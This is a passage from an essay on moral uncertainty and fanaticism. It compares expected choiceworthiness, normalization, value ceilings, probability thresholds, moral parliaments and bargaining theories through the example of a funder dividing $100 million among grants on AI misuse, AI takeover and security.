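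Lockhart wanted to treat moral views fairly by giving equal influence to views with equal credence. MacAskill and colleagues share this aim but argue that giving views equal ranges doesn't achieve it. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is as wrong as anything can be. If both views have the same range across all possible acts, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

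They would instead equalize variance, the average squared distance of a view's scores from their mean. In practice, this means subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. An absolutist view puts almost every act at the top or bottom of its scale, so its scores have a large standard deviation for their range, and dividing by it shrinks them more than it would shrink less extreme scores with the same range.

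Two general arguments also support equalizing variance across views. First, a view that scores all options equally has no influence on a choice, so we can measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. That distance depends only on the standard deviation of the scores. Second, we can measure a view's influence by how much better the decision becomes, according to that view, when credence in it rises slightly. Equalizing this improvement across views also leads to equal variance.

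For the $100 million, the two methods agree. Each view's scores are 0, 0.8 and 1 in some order, so their spreads already match.

With both methods, the result can depend on options nobody would choose, and this weakness matters for real budgets. Suppose security work is unavailable and someone adds the option of doing nothing, which saves no one. The range-normalized totals are then as follows.

| Options on the list | Misuse work | Takeover work | Security work |
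|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, takeover, security | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Misuse, takeover | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Misuse, takeover, doing nothing | 0.61 | 0.70 | – |

Doing nothing is now the worst option on both views. Takeover work saves 40,000 present people, so its score on the present-generation view rises from 0 to 0.5. Misuse work rises only from 0 to 0.02 on the longtermist view, because its billion future lives are a fiftieth of takeover work's 50 billion. Adding this third option moves the whole budget from misuse to takeover, even though the funder rejects it.

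The ranking reverses in the same way under "variance voting", the method MacAskill and colleagues propose. It also depends on how the funder counts options. If the funder lists takeover work as two equally good grants, next to misuse work and doing nothing, misuse work wins again. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a share of the total weight and dividing that share when the option splits in two. But someone still has to set the shares, and neither moral view determines what they should be. If the other two options have equal shares, takeover work wins with a third of the total weight and loses with half of it.

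Normalizing across all conceivable options would stop rejected options from mattering. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively decide against it, partly because no one could work out how a grant compares with all of them, but they accept that a reasonable person might disagree.

They also have two suggestions specifically for absolutist views. One is to treat such a view as only a ranking, without any measure of how much better one option is than another, and to give each option a point for every option ranked below it. If we did this to both of the funder's views, misuse work would win with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for security work and 0.8 for takeover work. But both views do include how much better one option is than another, and there is no good reason to ignore that information.

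The other suggestion is to be unsure about the exchange rate between theories. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by lying. He might think that a life has the same value on absolutism and utilitarianism, which makes the lie infinitely bad on absolutism. Or he might think that a lie is equally bad on both, which makes saving lives infinitely important on utilitarianism. If his credence in the second comparison is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. This is the right answer, but it comes from weighing one infinite stake against another, so the suggestion doesn't seem to solve the problem of fanaticism.

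Baker objects that normalization ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding account of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. Far more is at stake if Singer is right, so most of this person's time and money should go to helping others, but normalization gives leisure such as bowling an equal claim on them. In the running example, we could multiply every figure for future lives by a million without changing any score.

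MacAskill and colleagues could reply that they propose variance voting only for views with no common scale, whose stakes can't be compared. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help this funder, whose two views agree about the value of a present life and so share a scale. Normalizing such views discards real information about the stakes, and without a common scale MEC can't compute totals for one view to dominate.

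### Putting a ceiling on value

A ceiling on value would mean that there are no astronomical stakes. It matters a great deal where the ceiling goes.

One place to set a limit is inside the longtermist view. The two grants described earlier each save 50 billion future lives in expectation, one with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives and the other with a 1 in 20 trillion chance of saving 10^24. If no future can count for more than 10^14 lives, the second grant's value falls from 50 billion to 5, while the first keeps its full value. This ceiling removes the appeal of the long shot but doesn't reduce swamping, since takeover work of the first kind still beats misuse work as easily as before.

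The other place is the score that enters the average. In a method that Baker calls Maximize Expected Utility, the funder passes each view's choiceworthiness, x, through a curve such as

U(x) = B × tanh(x / B).

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and then flattens towards 1, so U is close to x for small values and never exceeds B. Baker's example is someone with credence 0.99999 in a moderate view and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. Two options score 10 and 5 on the moderate view, and 5 and 1,000,000 on the fanatical one. Under MEC, the second option wins by about 15 to 10. With B set at 100, the first wins by 9.97 to 5.

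For the $100 million, the answer depends on B, which we can measure in lives:

- If B is 10 billion, takeover work wins, as under MEC.
- If B is 1 billion, takeover work and security work both reach the ceiling on the longtermist view, and the present-generation view breaks the tie in favour of security work.
- If B is 100 million, all three options reach the ceiling, and misuse work wins.

Takeover work loses its lead only if B is below about 6.4 billion, less than the number of people alive today. A funder with such a low ceiling would have strange priorities in other cases. At a B of 1 billion, saving eight billion people instead of four billion would count as saving only about 670,000 more lives. Baker makes the same objection. Suppose one moral view, with a credence of 0.49, puts 100,000 units at stake, and a rival, with a credence of 0.51, puts 10,000 at stake. With a ceiling of 100,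 both count as 100 and the rival wins because its credence is higher, even though the first view seems to deserve more weight.

This second ceiling also doesn't penalize the long shot. The longtermist view multiplies probability by value before the funder applies the curve, so both grants enter the curve with an expected value of 50 billion.

A ceiling on value within moral views limits fanaticism only if every view has one. The Total View has none, because each extra happy life adds as much value as the last. Baker cites Bradley Monton's remark that the well-being of an additional orphan matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. A version of the Total View with a ceiling would be a rival theory, and it would be overconfident to have no credence in the original.

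### Ignoring small probabilities

Another remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. This doesn't change how the funder weighs moral views, because a credence of 0.4 in longtermism is not small. It can change how the funder evaluates a grant's chance of success. With a threshold of one in a million, the grant with a 1 in 2,000 chance would still count, but the one with a 1 in 20 trillion chance would not. If all the future benefits in the example were as unlikely as the second grant's success, only present lives would count and misuse work would rank higher.

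In the abstract of *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) warns against dismissing longtermism this way, because it is hard to find a rule that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo also thinks it would be naive to hold that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

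Thresholds also have technical problems. The outcome can depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. A 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing takeover might consist of a thousand different ways for the grant to succeed, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million. If the funder checks them one at a time against a threshold of one in a million, the funder will ignore them all. Baker lists other difficulties from recent work. Threshold rules treat a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny risk of doom as a sure penny, which should worry anyone who works on existential risk. They also either permit options that are plainly no better and possibly worse than an alternative, or leave people open to a series of trades that is bound to lose them money.

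Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility reduces the weight given to probabilities, but not necessarily to zero. In one of Buchak's examples, a probability p counts as p². The funder's 0.4 would then count as 0.16, and takeover work would still beat security work by about 8 billion to 6.4 billion. A large enough payoff can offset the reduction as long as the weight stays above zero.

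Some philosophers propose that we may ignore whatever we know to be false, even if our credence in it isn't quite zero. We plausibly know that a mugger who promises astronomical rewards is lying. But Baker points out that we don't know that longtermism is false. Nor do we know that every inflated version of an ordinary moral view is false, such as a present-generation view on which each life matters 100 million times as much as usual. The inflated version ranks every option as the original does, and for the same reasons, so we can't distinguish the two by the usual ways of testing moral theories.

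Baker adds a second argument. Suppose a view counts as fanatical once someone inflates it by a factor of k. Anyone who rejected the version at exactly k as fanatical would probably also have rejected, wrongly, a version just below k. Their belief that the version at k is false therefore isn't knowledge, because they could so easily have been mistaken. This seems right near the borderline, but it leaves open whether we can know that wildly inflated versions are false. For those, Baker has to rely on the first argument.

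### Asking what one would want

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests changing what the numbers mean. MEC uses the value that an option has according to a moral view. Makins would use how much the decision-maker would desire the option, supposing that the view were true. The formula keeps its shape:

ED(A) = d(A | T₁) × P(T₁) + d(A | T₂) × P(T₂) + …,

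where P(T) is the credence in view T and d(A | T) is the strength of the desire for A on the supposition that T is true. Since all the desires belong to one person, they share a scale. The method also covers moral codes that come without numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, because people can still ask what they would want if such a code were correct.

Suppose that when the funder imagines the present-generation view is true, they prefer misuse work to takeover work with a strength of 1, and when they imagine longtermism is true, they prefer takeover work to misuse work with a strength of g. In both cases, their desire for security work is four-fifths of the way from their desire for the worst option to their desire for the best. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.6 for misuse work, 0.48 + 0.32g for security work and 0.4g for takeover work. Misuse work wins if g is below 0.375, security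 work if g is between 0.375 and 6, and takeover work if g is above 6. When choiceworthiness is measured in lives saved, MEC in effect sets g at about 1.2 million.

A g of 3 or 10 fits real people better than a g of 1.2 million, because hardly anyone who comes to accept longtermism starts to care a million times as much about where a grant goes. The method is still sensitive to stakes, because people usually care more when more is at stake.

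One worry is that Makins's proposal permits too much. Makins lets desires reflect a compromise between morality and self-interest, and argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing the best means to one's ends, doesn't require any particular degree of moral commitment. People whose desires fall short are still open to moral criticism. A theory of rationality can reasonably leave that criticism to morality, but this gives a conscientious funder little help. A foundation choosing between two ways of saving lives has hardly any self-interest to weigh against morality. If its trustees ask how strongly they *ought* to want takeover work, supposing that longtermism is true, they may well arrive back at 1.2 million. Makins accepts that swamping can persist for people with extreme desires, but sees nothing wrong with that, since the desires are their own.

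### Trimming the extremes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose dropping outlying moral views before taking an average, as statisticians often do with data. For each option, they order the views from the lowest score to the highest, drop views from each end with a combined credence of at most k, and average the rest. They also propose a version that uses the median, the score with no more than half of the credence on either side.

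Their example is a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms in time. There is a 50% chance that four people are trapped in the left room, and one person has certainly collapsed in the right room. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and assigns −1 to entering the left room and −2 to entering the right. A deontological view on which the robot must save anyone in immediate danger has a credence of 0.01 and assigns −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right. Under MEC, the robot goes right, because that option scores −11.98 and going left scores −100.99. If k is 0.1, the deontological view is excluded and the robot goes left.

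Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, whatever views one starts with, one can add views with a combined credence of at most k that determine the ranking even when all the other views disagree. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small. The trimmed average is safe from views whose combined credence is no more than the share it trims, and the median is safe from any minority.

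Trimming favours spending the $100 million on takeover work if k is below 0.4, since longtermism is then kept, and on misuse work if k is 0.4 or more, since longtermism is then excluded. The median also favours misuse work. Trimming never favours security work, because it counts the longtermist numbers either in full or not at all.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one view has more than half the credence, the median ignores every other view, whatever its stakes. They suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. But with k at 0.1, a funder whose credence in longtermism rose from 0.10 to 0.11 would move the entire budget from misuse to takeover, which seems an implausibly large response to such a small change.

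### Is fanaticism really a mistake?

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism. In its opening example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy malaria nets that will certainly save one life or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. According to expected value theory, the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism uses only finite values: for any tiny probability and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that a chance of the larger value at that probability is better than the smaller value for certain.

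Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

The positive case for fanaticism starts from what happens if we reject it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person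 has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

There are only three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas consider all of them unpalatable:

- A *reckless* theory approves of the whole series, and so prefers a minuscule chance of a vast prize to a sure thing, however good.
- A *timid* theory rejects some swap along the way, and so turns down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
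- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each swap but not of the series, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

About 23,000 swaps of this sort would turn a grant with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a large future into one with a 1 in 20 trillion chance of saving a vastly larger future. A funder who likes the first grant but refuses the last has to either identify a swap that made the grant worse or give up transitivity.

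Timid theories also make choices depend on things that nobody can affect. If the total value of history has a ceiling, how much value future lives add depends on how close history already is to that ceiling. A funder might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing between work on AI misuse and work on AI takeover. Wilkinson thinks implications like this are worse than fanaticism.

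They are certainly awkward, but there are also considerations on the other side. If our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, that also weakens the intuition that each of the devil's swaps is an improvement. Recklessness has its own problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it makes any chance of an infinite payoff more important than any finite good. Baker describes how that could lead philosophers to search comparative religion and mysticism for moral theories with ever larger infinite stakes. A funder who reasoned this way would care about pathogens and misaligned AI only insofar as they changed the odds of something infinite.

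### How partial credence brings fanaticism back

A funder might hope to avoid all this by finding a ceiling on value more plausible than not. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility, and has any credence at all in recklessness, must be reckless too. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, sets out a simple version of the argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that value has a ceiling and that it has none, and that if it has none you should maximize its expected amount. You can choose one of three deals:

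- Deal A pays 50,000 units of value if value has a ceiling.
- Deal B pays 10 billion units if it has none.
- Deal C gives a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value if it has none.

The argument then has four steps.

1. B is better than A, because it is just as likely to pay and pays far more.
2. C is better than B. Both pay only if value has no ceiling, and in that case any chance of infinite value is better than a finite amount.
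3. By transitivity, C is better than A.
4. Having less credence in unlimited value doesn't help. Even if it were only 1 in 10 billion, a good enough long shot would still win.

The argument works without infinite value. Suppose the funder divides the 0.4 credence in longtermism equally between a version on which no future counts for more than 10^14 lives and a version with no ceiling. The grant with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives is worth 0.4 × 50 billion, or 20 billion. The 1 in 20 trillion grant is worth only about 10 billion, because it has almost no value on the version with a ceiling. But if the future it might save had 3 × 10^24 lives instead of 10^24, it would be worth 30 billion and would beat the first grant. Even at a credence of 0.001 in the version with no ceiling, the long shot would still win if the future had a little over 400 times 10^24 lives, so the ceiling raises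 the number of lives required but doesn't prevent long shots from winning.

A critic could reject transitivity at step 3, but few people want to. Step 1 assumes that a unit of value means the same thing whether or not value has a ceiling. Michael O'Connor, commenting on the post, denies that value is a countable quantity, let alone one with a common scale across theories. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs only one outcome on the unbounded view that is clearly better than a given outcome on the bounded view. That reply is persuasive for two versions of longtermism that differ only in whether value has a ceiling. O'Connor's objection is stronger against comparisons between theories with little in common, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the argument extends to comparisons between consequentialism and deontology.

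Step 2 is the best one to reject. It assumes that if value has no upper limit, we should be neutral about risk, but these are separate claims. Someone could believe that every extra happy life adds as much value as the last and still think it irrational to pursue a 1 in 10^100 chance. MacAskill and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, treating moral theories as rankings of outcomes and leaving decisions under uncertainty to a theory of rationality that applies to people whether or not they believe it. They use the distinction to overrule moral views that reject expected value, but a critic with a non-fanatical theory of rationality could also use it to overrule risk-neutral views.

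Baker shows why it isn't enough for the critic to be fairly confident in such a theory. In the earlier example of the moderate and fanatical views, MEC scores the two options at about 10 and 15, while the method with a ceiling scores them at 9.97 and 5. Someone unsure which method is right might want to average these scores. But as the fanatical view's stakes grow, MEC's score of 15 grows without limit while the other method's score of 5 hardly changes, so the average would end up following MEC's ranking. To prevent this, the critic has to say that people who are unsure about decision theory should follow the correct one without hedging. Baker calls this position "hard externalism" and leaves open whether it can succeed.

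This position is uncomfortable for anyone who accepts the usual argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). On that argument, Sophie should hedge because she can't tell whether her doubt about eating chicken is factual or moral. A funder who hesitates over a 1 in 20 trillion chance may be equally unable to tell whether the doubt is about what matters or about how to treat risk. The critic also needs a non-fanatical decision theory, which must be either timid or non-transitive.

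Even if the critic succeeds, the allocation of the $100 million may not change. Neither a credence of 0.4 in longtermism nor a 1 in 2,000 chance of success is tiny. If a grant for takeover work has similar odds, a rule that excludes only tiny probabilities still gives it the whole budget.

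## Moral parliaments, bargaining and dividing resources by credence

Another approach replaces averaging with bargaining. The funder imagines people who are each certain of one moral view, gives them power in proportion to the funder's credence in that view, and asks what they would agree to do with the $100 million. Two people can strike a bargain without working out whose gain is larger, so the funder needs no common scale for choiceworthiness. Supporters of a view also get no extra power if the stakes are higher on that view.

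### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, described an imaginary parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues to get what they want on the few they care about most. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with Toby Ord, called it a metaphor that left much undetermined.

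*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) filled in many of the details, most importantly the voting rule. Suppose the funder's parliament has 100 members, 60 for the present-generation view and 40 for the longtermist view. Under majority rule, the 60 have no reason to negotiate with the other 40, so they vote to give misuse work the whole $100 million. On the rescaled scores, that outcome is worth 1 to the 60 and 0 to the longtermists.

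Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise. If the funder's delegates make no deal, misuse work has a 60% chance of winning and takeover work has a 40% chance. The expected scores are

present-generation view: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
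longtermist view: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If all 100 votes go to security work, it is certain to win and scores 0.8 on both views. The majority now has a reason to bargain, because without a deal the 40 longtermist votes create a 40% chance of its worst outcome.

But the deal has to be binding. If the longtermists keep to it while the other 60 vote for misuse work, the 60 can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If only the longtermists break it, they can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. If both sides break it, their expectations return to 0.6 and 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and real politicians might well break the deal, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates keep their promises.

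A lottery will also sometimes choose an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a trick they take from Bostrom. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins, which members of a real parliament would soon notice.

Newberry and Ord apply the rule to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie. Thirty also care about vertebrates and want the clams, ten care about all animals and want the curry, and twenty think that eating pork is always wrong. Sixty delegates therefore have a reason to bargain votes away from the pie, and ten have a reason to do the same with the clams. Few delegates rank the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it, so it probably wins, although this is a judgement about how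 the bargaining would go rather than a calculation.

They also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. When each extreme option is excellent on one view and barely acceptable on the other, MEC picks a middle option only for a narrow range of exchange rates between the views, as it did with security work. It would never pick a middle option scoring, say, 0.45 on both views, because some mixture of misuse and takeover work would always do better. Some parliaments might pick such an option, but if delegates value lotteries by their average result, the parliament Newberry and Ord recommend would not, because the present-generation delegates can expect 0.6 without a deal and would refuse 0.45.

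With the trick in place, the rule protects a minority only when a good compromise exists. If there is no security work to fund, the delegates have no compromise to agree on. The vote is 60 to 40, misuse work gets all the funding, and the longtermists do no better than under majority rule. An actual lottery would have given them a 40% chance of winning.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge another serious defect: majority preferences can form a cycle, as they also can under the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. They think avoiding fanaticism all but requires accepting this defect. In terms of the devil's tickets, a parliament avoids both recklessness and timidity by being non-transitive.

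### Nash bargaining

The voting rule gives delegates a reason to compromise but doesn't determine which compromise they reach. If they can divide the budget, security work is only one of many deals that beat the lottery. They could spend $50 million on misuse work and $50 million on security work, for scores of 0.9 and 0.4, or $75 million on security work and $25 million on takeover work, for scores of 0.6 and 0.85. They could also choose any deal between these two.

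Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard answer from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It requires a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Let u₁(a) and u₂(a) be the scores of option a on the two views, d₁ and d₂ their scores at the disagreement point, and p₁ and p₂ the credences. Among the options that leave neither side worse off than disagreement, the solution is the one with the largest value of

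(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂.

Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that gives either view nothing scores zero, however much it gives the other. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a thousand multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

Suppose that if the funder's talks fail, each view gets its worst result, a score of 0. The totals are then as follows.

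| Use of the $100 million | Scores on the two views | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| All to security work | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 0.80 |
| $90 million to security, $10 million to misuse | 0.82 and 0.72 | 0.82^0.6 × 0.72^0.4 ≈ 0.78 |
| $60 million to misuse, $40 million to takeover | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.51 |
| All to misuse work | 1 and 0 | 1^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0 |

Security work gets everything at any credence in longtermism between 0.2 and 0.8. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a similar example in which a compromise that scores 0.7 on both views wins at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. A compromise that scores higher on both views wins across a wider range of credences, so the exact credences matter less.

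When there is no compromise option, they prove that bargaining from this disagreement point divides resources in proportion to credence. For the funder, that means $60 million for misuse work and $40 million for takeover work. Many people are drawn to splitting their donations this way, but MEC can justify it only if returns diminish at the right rate.

But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash solution rates a lottery as highly as a split if the lottery gives the full $100 million to misuse work with probability 0.6 and to takeover work with probability 0.4, because the expected scores are the same. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally content with the lottery, and take this to be a point in favour of MEC. It does suggest that the formula doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

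In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of MEC, one that normalizes the views. In the version published in 2024, they considered it an open question which was better.

### Giving each view its own money

Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, starts from the intuition that it is right to split resources between moral views. In one example, an investment banker has 60% credence in the view that donations should go to global health and 40% in the view that they should go to future generations. Lloyd thinks the banker should divide the donations 60–40. Suppose that, on a common scale, each view assigns a value of 5 to each percent of the donations that goes to its own cause and 1 to each percent that goes to the other. MEC then recommends giving everything to global health, because the expected total is 260 + 0.8h,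 where h is the percentage that goes to health, and this is highest when h is 100.

Lloyd gets the 60–40 split by imagining an economic agent for each view who owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that view. The agents can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. This resembles dividing a budget among worldviews, as described in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification*, but in Lloyd's version contracts can move the final spending far from the initial shares.

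For the funder, the present-generation agent owns $60 million and the longtermist agent owns $40 million. Without trade, they spend it on misuse work and takeover work, for scores of 0.6 and 0.4. In lives, the results are

present lives: 0.6 × 80,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 = 64,000
future lives: 0.6 × 1 billion + 0.4 × 50 billion = 20.6 billion.

Security work would save 72,000 present lives and 40.2 billion future ones. Neither agent would choose it when acting alone, but both do better if they sign a contract to pool their money and spend it on security work.

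*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this into the Moral Marketplace Theory. The theory uses the Nash formula, but it takes the credence shares as the disagreement point and doesn't use the credences as exponents. If security work gets all the money, the gains over the disagreement point are 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and their product is 0.08. No other division has a higher product, so security work gets the full $100 million.

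Lloyd's earlier paper uses another rule, because some moral views treat risk in ways that the Nash formula can't handle. The rule considers only deals that leave neither agent worse off than without trade, and it excludes a deal if another would be better for both. Each agent ranks the remaining deals, and the rule picks the one whose lowest ranking is highest. When two agents want opposite things, the rule picks the deal in the middle of the range.

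For the funder, the range runs from $50 million each for misuse and security work to $75 million for security work and $25 million for takeover work. Crossing it means moving $50 million from misuse to security work, then $25 million from security to takeover work. Halfway through those $75 million of moves, misuse work has $12.5 million and security work has $87.5 million, for scores of 0.825 and 0.7. The present-generation agent does a little better than under the Nash formula because there is more room to move in that agent's favour.

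The need for contracts is clearest when the two agents' projects cancel out. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has equal credence in a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which it is gravely wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, she achieves nothing on either view. Malaria nets are second best on both views, so her agents would agree to spend the whole sum on them. The same problem could arise with AI if one agent wanted to speed it up for medical cures and the other wanted to slow it down to prevent takeover. Dividing the money by credence would then fund efforts that work against each other.

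A compromise option can be worse than security work and still make a deal possible. With equal credences and a divisible budget, it only has to be more than half as good as each side's favourite. Suppose the funder's security work scored only 0.55 on both views. The present-generation agent would refuse to put the whole budget into it, because it can get 0.6 without a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule would still put about $81 million into security work and $19 million into misuse work. That split scores about 0.64 on the present-generation view and 0.44 on the longtermist view.

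If the $100 million had to go to a single grant, the agents would own lottery tickets instead of dollars. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether the funder should hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it. One of the three finds randomizing plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The question arises only when no compromise is available, and choosing the most likely winner would then give everything to misuse work, as in the parliament.

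### What happens if the talks fail?

When real people negotiate, the disagreement point is a fact about the world, such as a strike or a war, but someone has to choose it when the negotiators are imaginary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst result for each view, a lottery weighted by credence, or doing nothing, and don't find any of them clearly right.

The choice makes no difference to the funder as long as security work is available. It wins from all three starting points. But without it, the choice can move tens of millions of dollars. Doing nothing would forgo 40,000 present lives even compared with takeover work, so the present-generation side has a lot to lose from a breakdown. The longtermist side cares almost as little for misuse work as for doing nothing. If m is the fraction of the budget that goes to misuse work, the Nash product in lives is

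(40,000 + 40,000m)^0.6 × (50 billion − 49 billion × m)^0.4,

which is largest when m is about 0.21. Misuse work gets $21 million and takeover work gets $79 million, though the present-generation view has the higher credence.

| Method | With security work available | Without security work |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $100m misuse | $100m misuse |
| Credence shares without trade | $60m misuse, $40m takeover | $60m misuse, $40m takeover |
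| Proportional chances bargaining, most votes wins | $100m security | $100m misuse |
| Nash, starting from each view's worst funded option | $100m security | $60m misuse, $40m takeover |
| Nash, starting from doing nothing | $100m security | $21m misuse, $79m takeover |
| Lloyd's property rights | $87.5m security, $12.5m misuse | $60m misuse, $40m takeover |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues | $100m security | $60m misuse, $40m takeover |

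Starting from the worst result also means that adding a bad option can change how the money is divided. If the funder adds doing nothing to the list of options, it becomes the worst result on both views, and $39 million moves from misuse to takeover work. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on one view and at least matches on the other. Range normalization has the same flaw and the same fix works for it, so this problem doesn't favour either method.

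Credence shares seem the most natural starting point for bargaining over a budget. They follow from the idea that each agent owns a share, and adding useless options can't change them. But starting there assumes the 60–40 split that the theory is supposed to support, so it won't make the split more convincing to someone who doubts that credence should translate into ownership.

A view's attitude to risk can also weaken its bargaining position, as Lloyd shows with the banker. Suppose the talks start from a lottery and the health view is risk-averse, valuing money for health by its square root. Its representative would accept as little as 36% for certain in place of a 60% chance of everything, because √0.36 = 0.6. Under the Nash formula, the health share falls from 60% to about 50%. The funder has the same credences as the banker, so a present-generation view with this attitude to risk would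 lose about $10 million. Risk aversion doesn't make a moral view less likely to be true, so Lloyd seems right to call this a defect.

### Dividing views into parties

If one acts on one's favourite view, the answer depends on how one divides up the views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of bargaining avoids this. Splitting the present-generation view into two identical views with credences of 0.3 replaces x^0.6 in the formula with x^0.3 × x^0.3, which is equal to it.

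Kaczmarek and colleagues' version leaves out the exponents, so splitting a view into identical versions can change the result. Suppose the funder splits the present-generation view into four such versions, each with a credence of 0.15. Together they still own $60 million, but their gain now enters the product four times and the longtermist gain only once. The best allocation shifts from $100 million for security work to $80 million for security work and $20 million for misuse work. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes, but it changes the allocation here. Putting the credences back as exponents returns the full $100 million to security work.

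Newberry and Ord argue that splitting a view is harmless in a parliament because delegates vote as individuals. Ninety utilitarians cast the same votes whether they belong to one party or ten. This is true only if they all want the same thing. Suppose security work is unavailable, 30 present-generation delegates favour a grant for detecting pathogens, and the other 30 favour one for stopping cyberattacks. They believe that a lottery will decide, so a misuse grant seems to have a 60% chance of winning even if they don't unite, and they see no reason to do so. But the funder avoids a lottery by choosing the option with the most votes, so takeover work gets the $100 million with 40 votes.

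### One decision or many?

The views can trade across decisions as well as within one. In an example from Lloyd, two views with equal credence each assign the most value to a different purchase, one available now and the other later. If each view controls half the money both times, each ends up with 750 units of value. If they trade, so that one controls all the spending now and the other controls it later, each gets 1,100.

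A funder who treats each decision separately misses these gains, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she takes the choices one at a time, the two views are deadlocked on each, and Nash bargaining recommends tossing a coin both times. If she takes them together, it recommends letting the two die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both views.

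The answer depends on how much Jenny bundles together. Only a plan for her whole life would avoid an arbitrary boundary, and nobody can make such a plan. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the boundary isn't arbitrary, because a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once. This rule is sensible for individuals but has an odd result for institutions. A foundation whose board can adopt a five-year plan should trade across five years of grants, while a foundation with the same moral beliefs whose board meets grant by grant should not.

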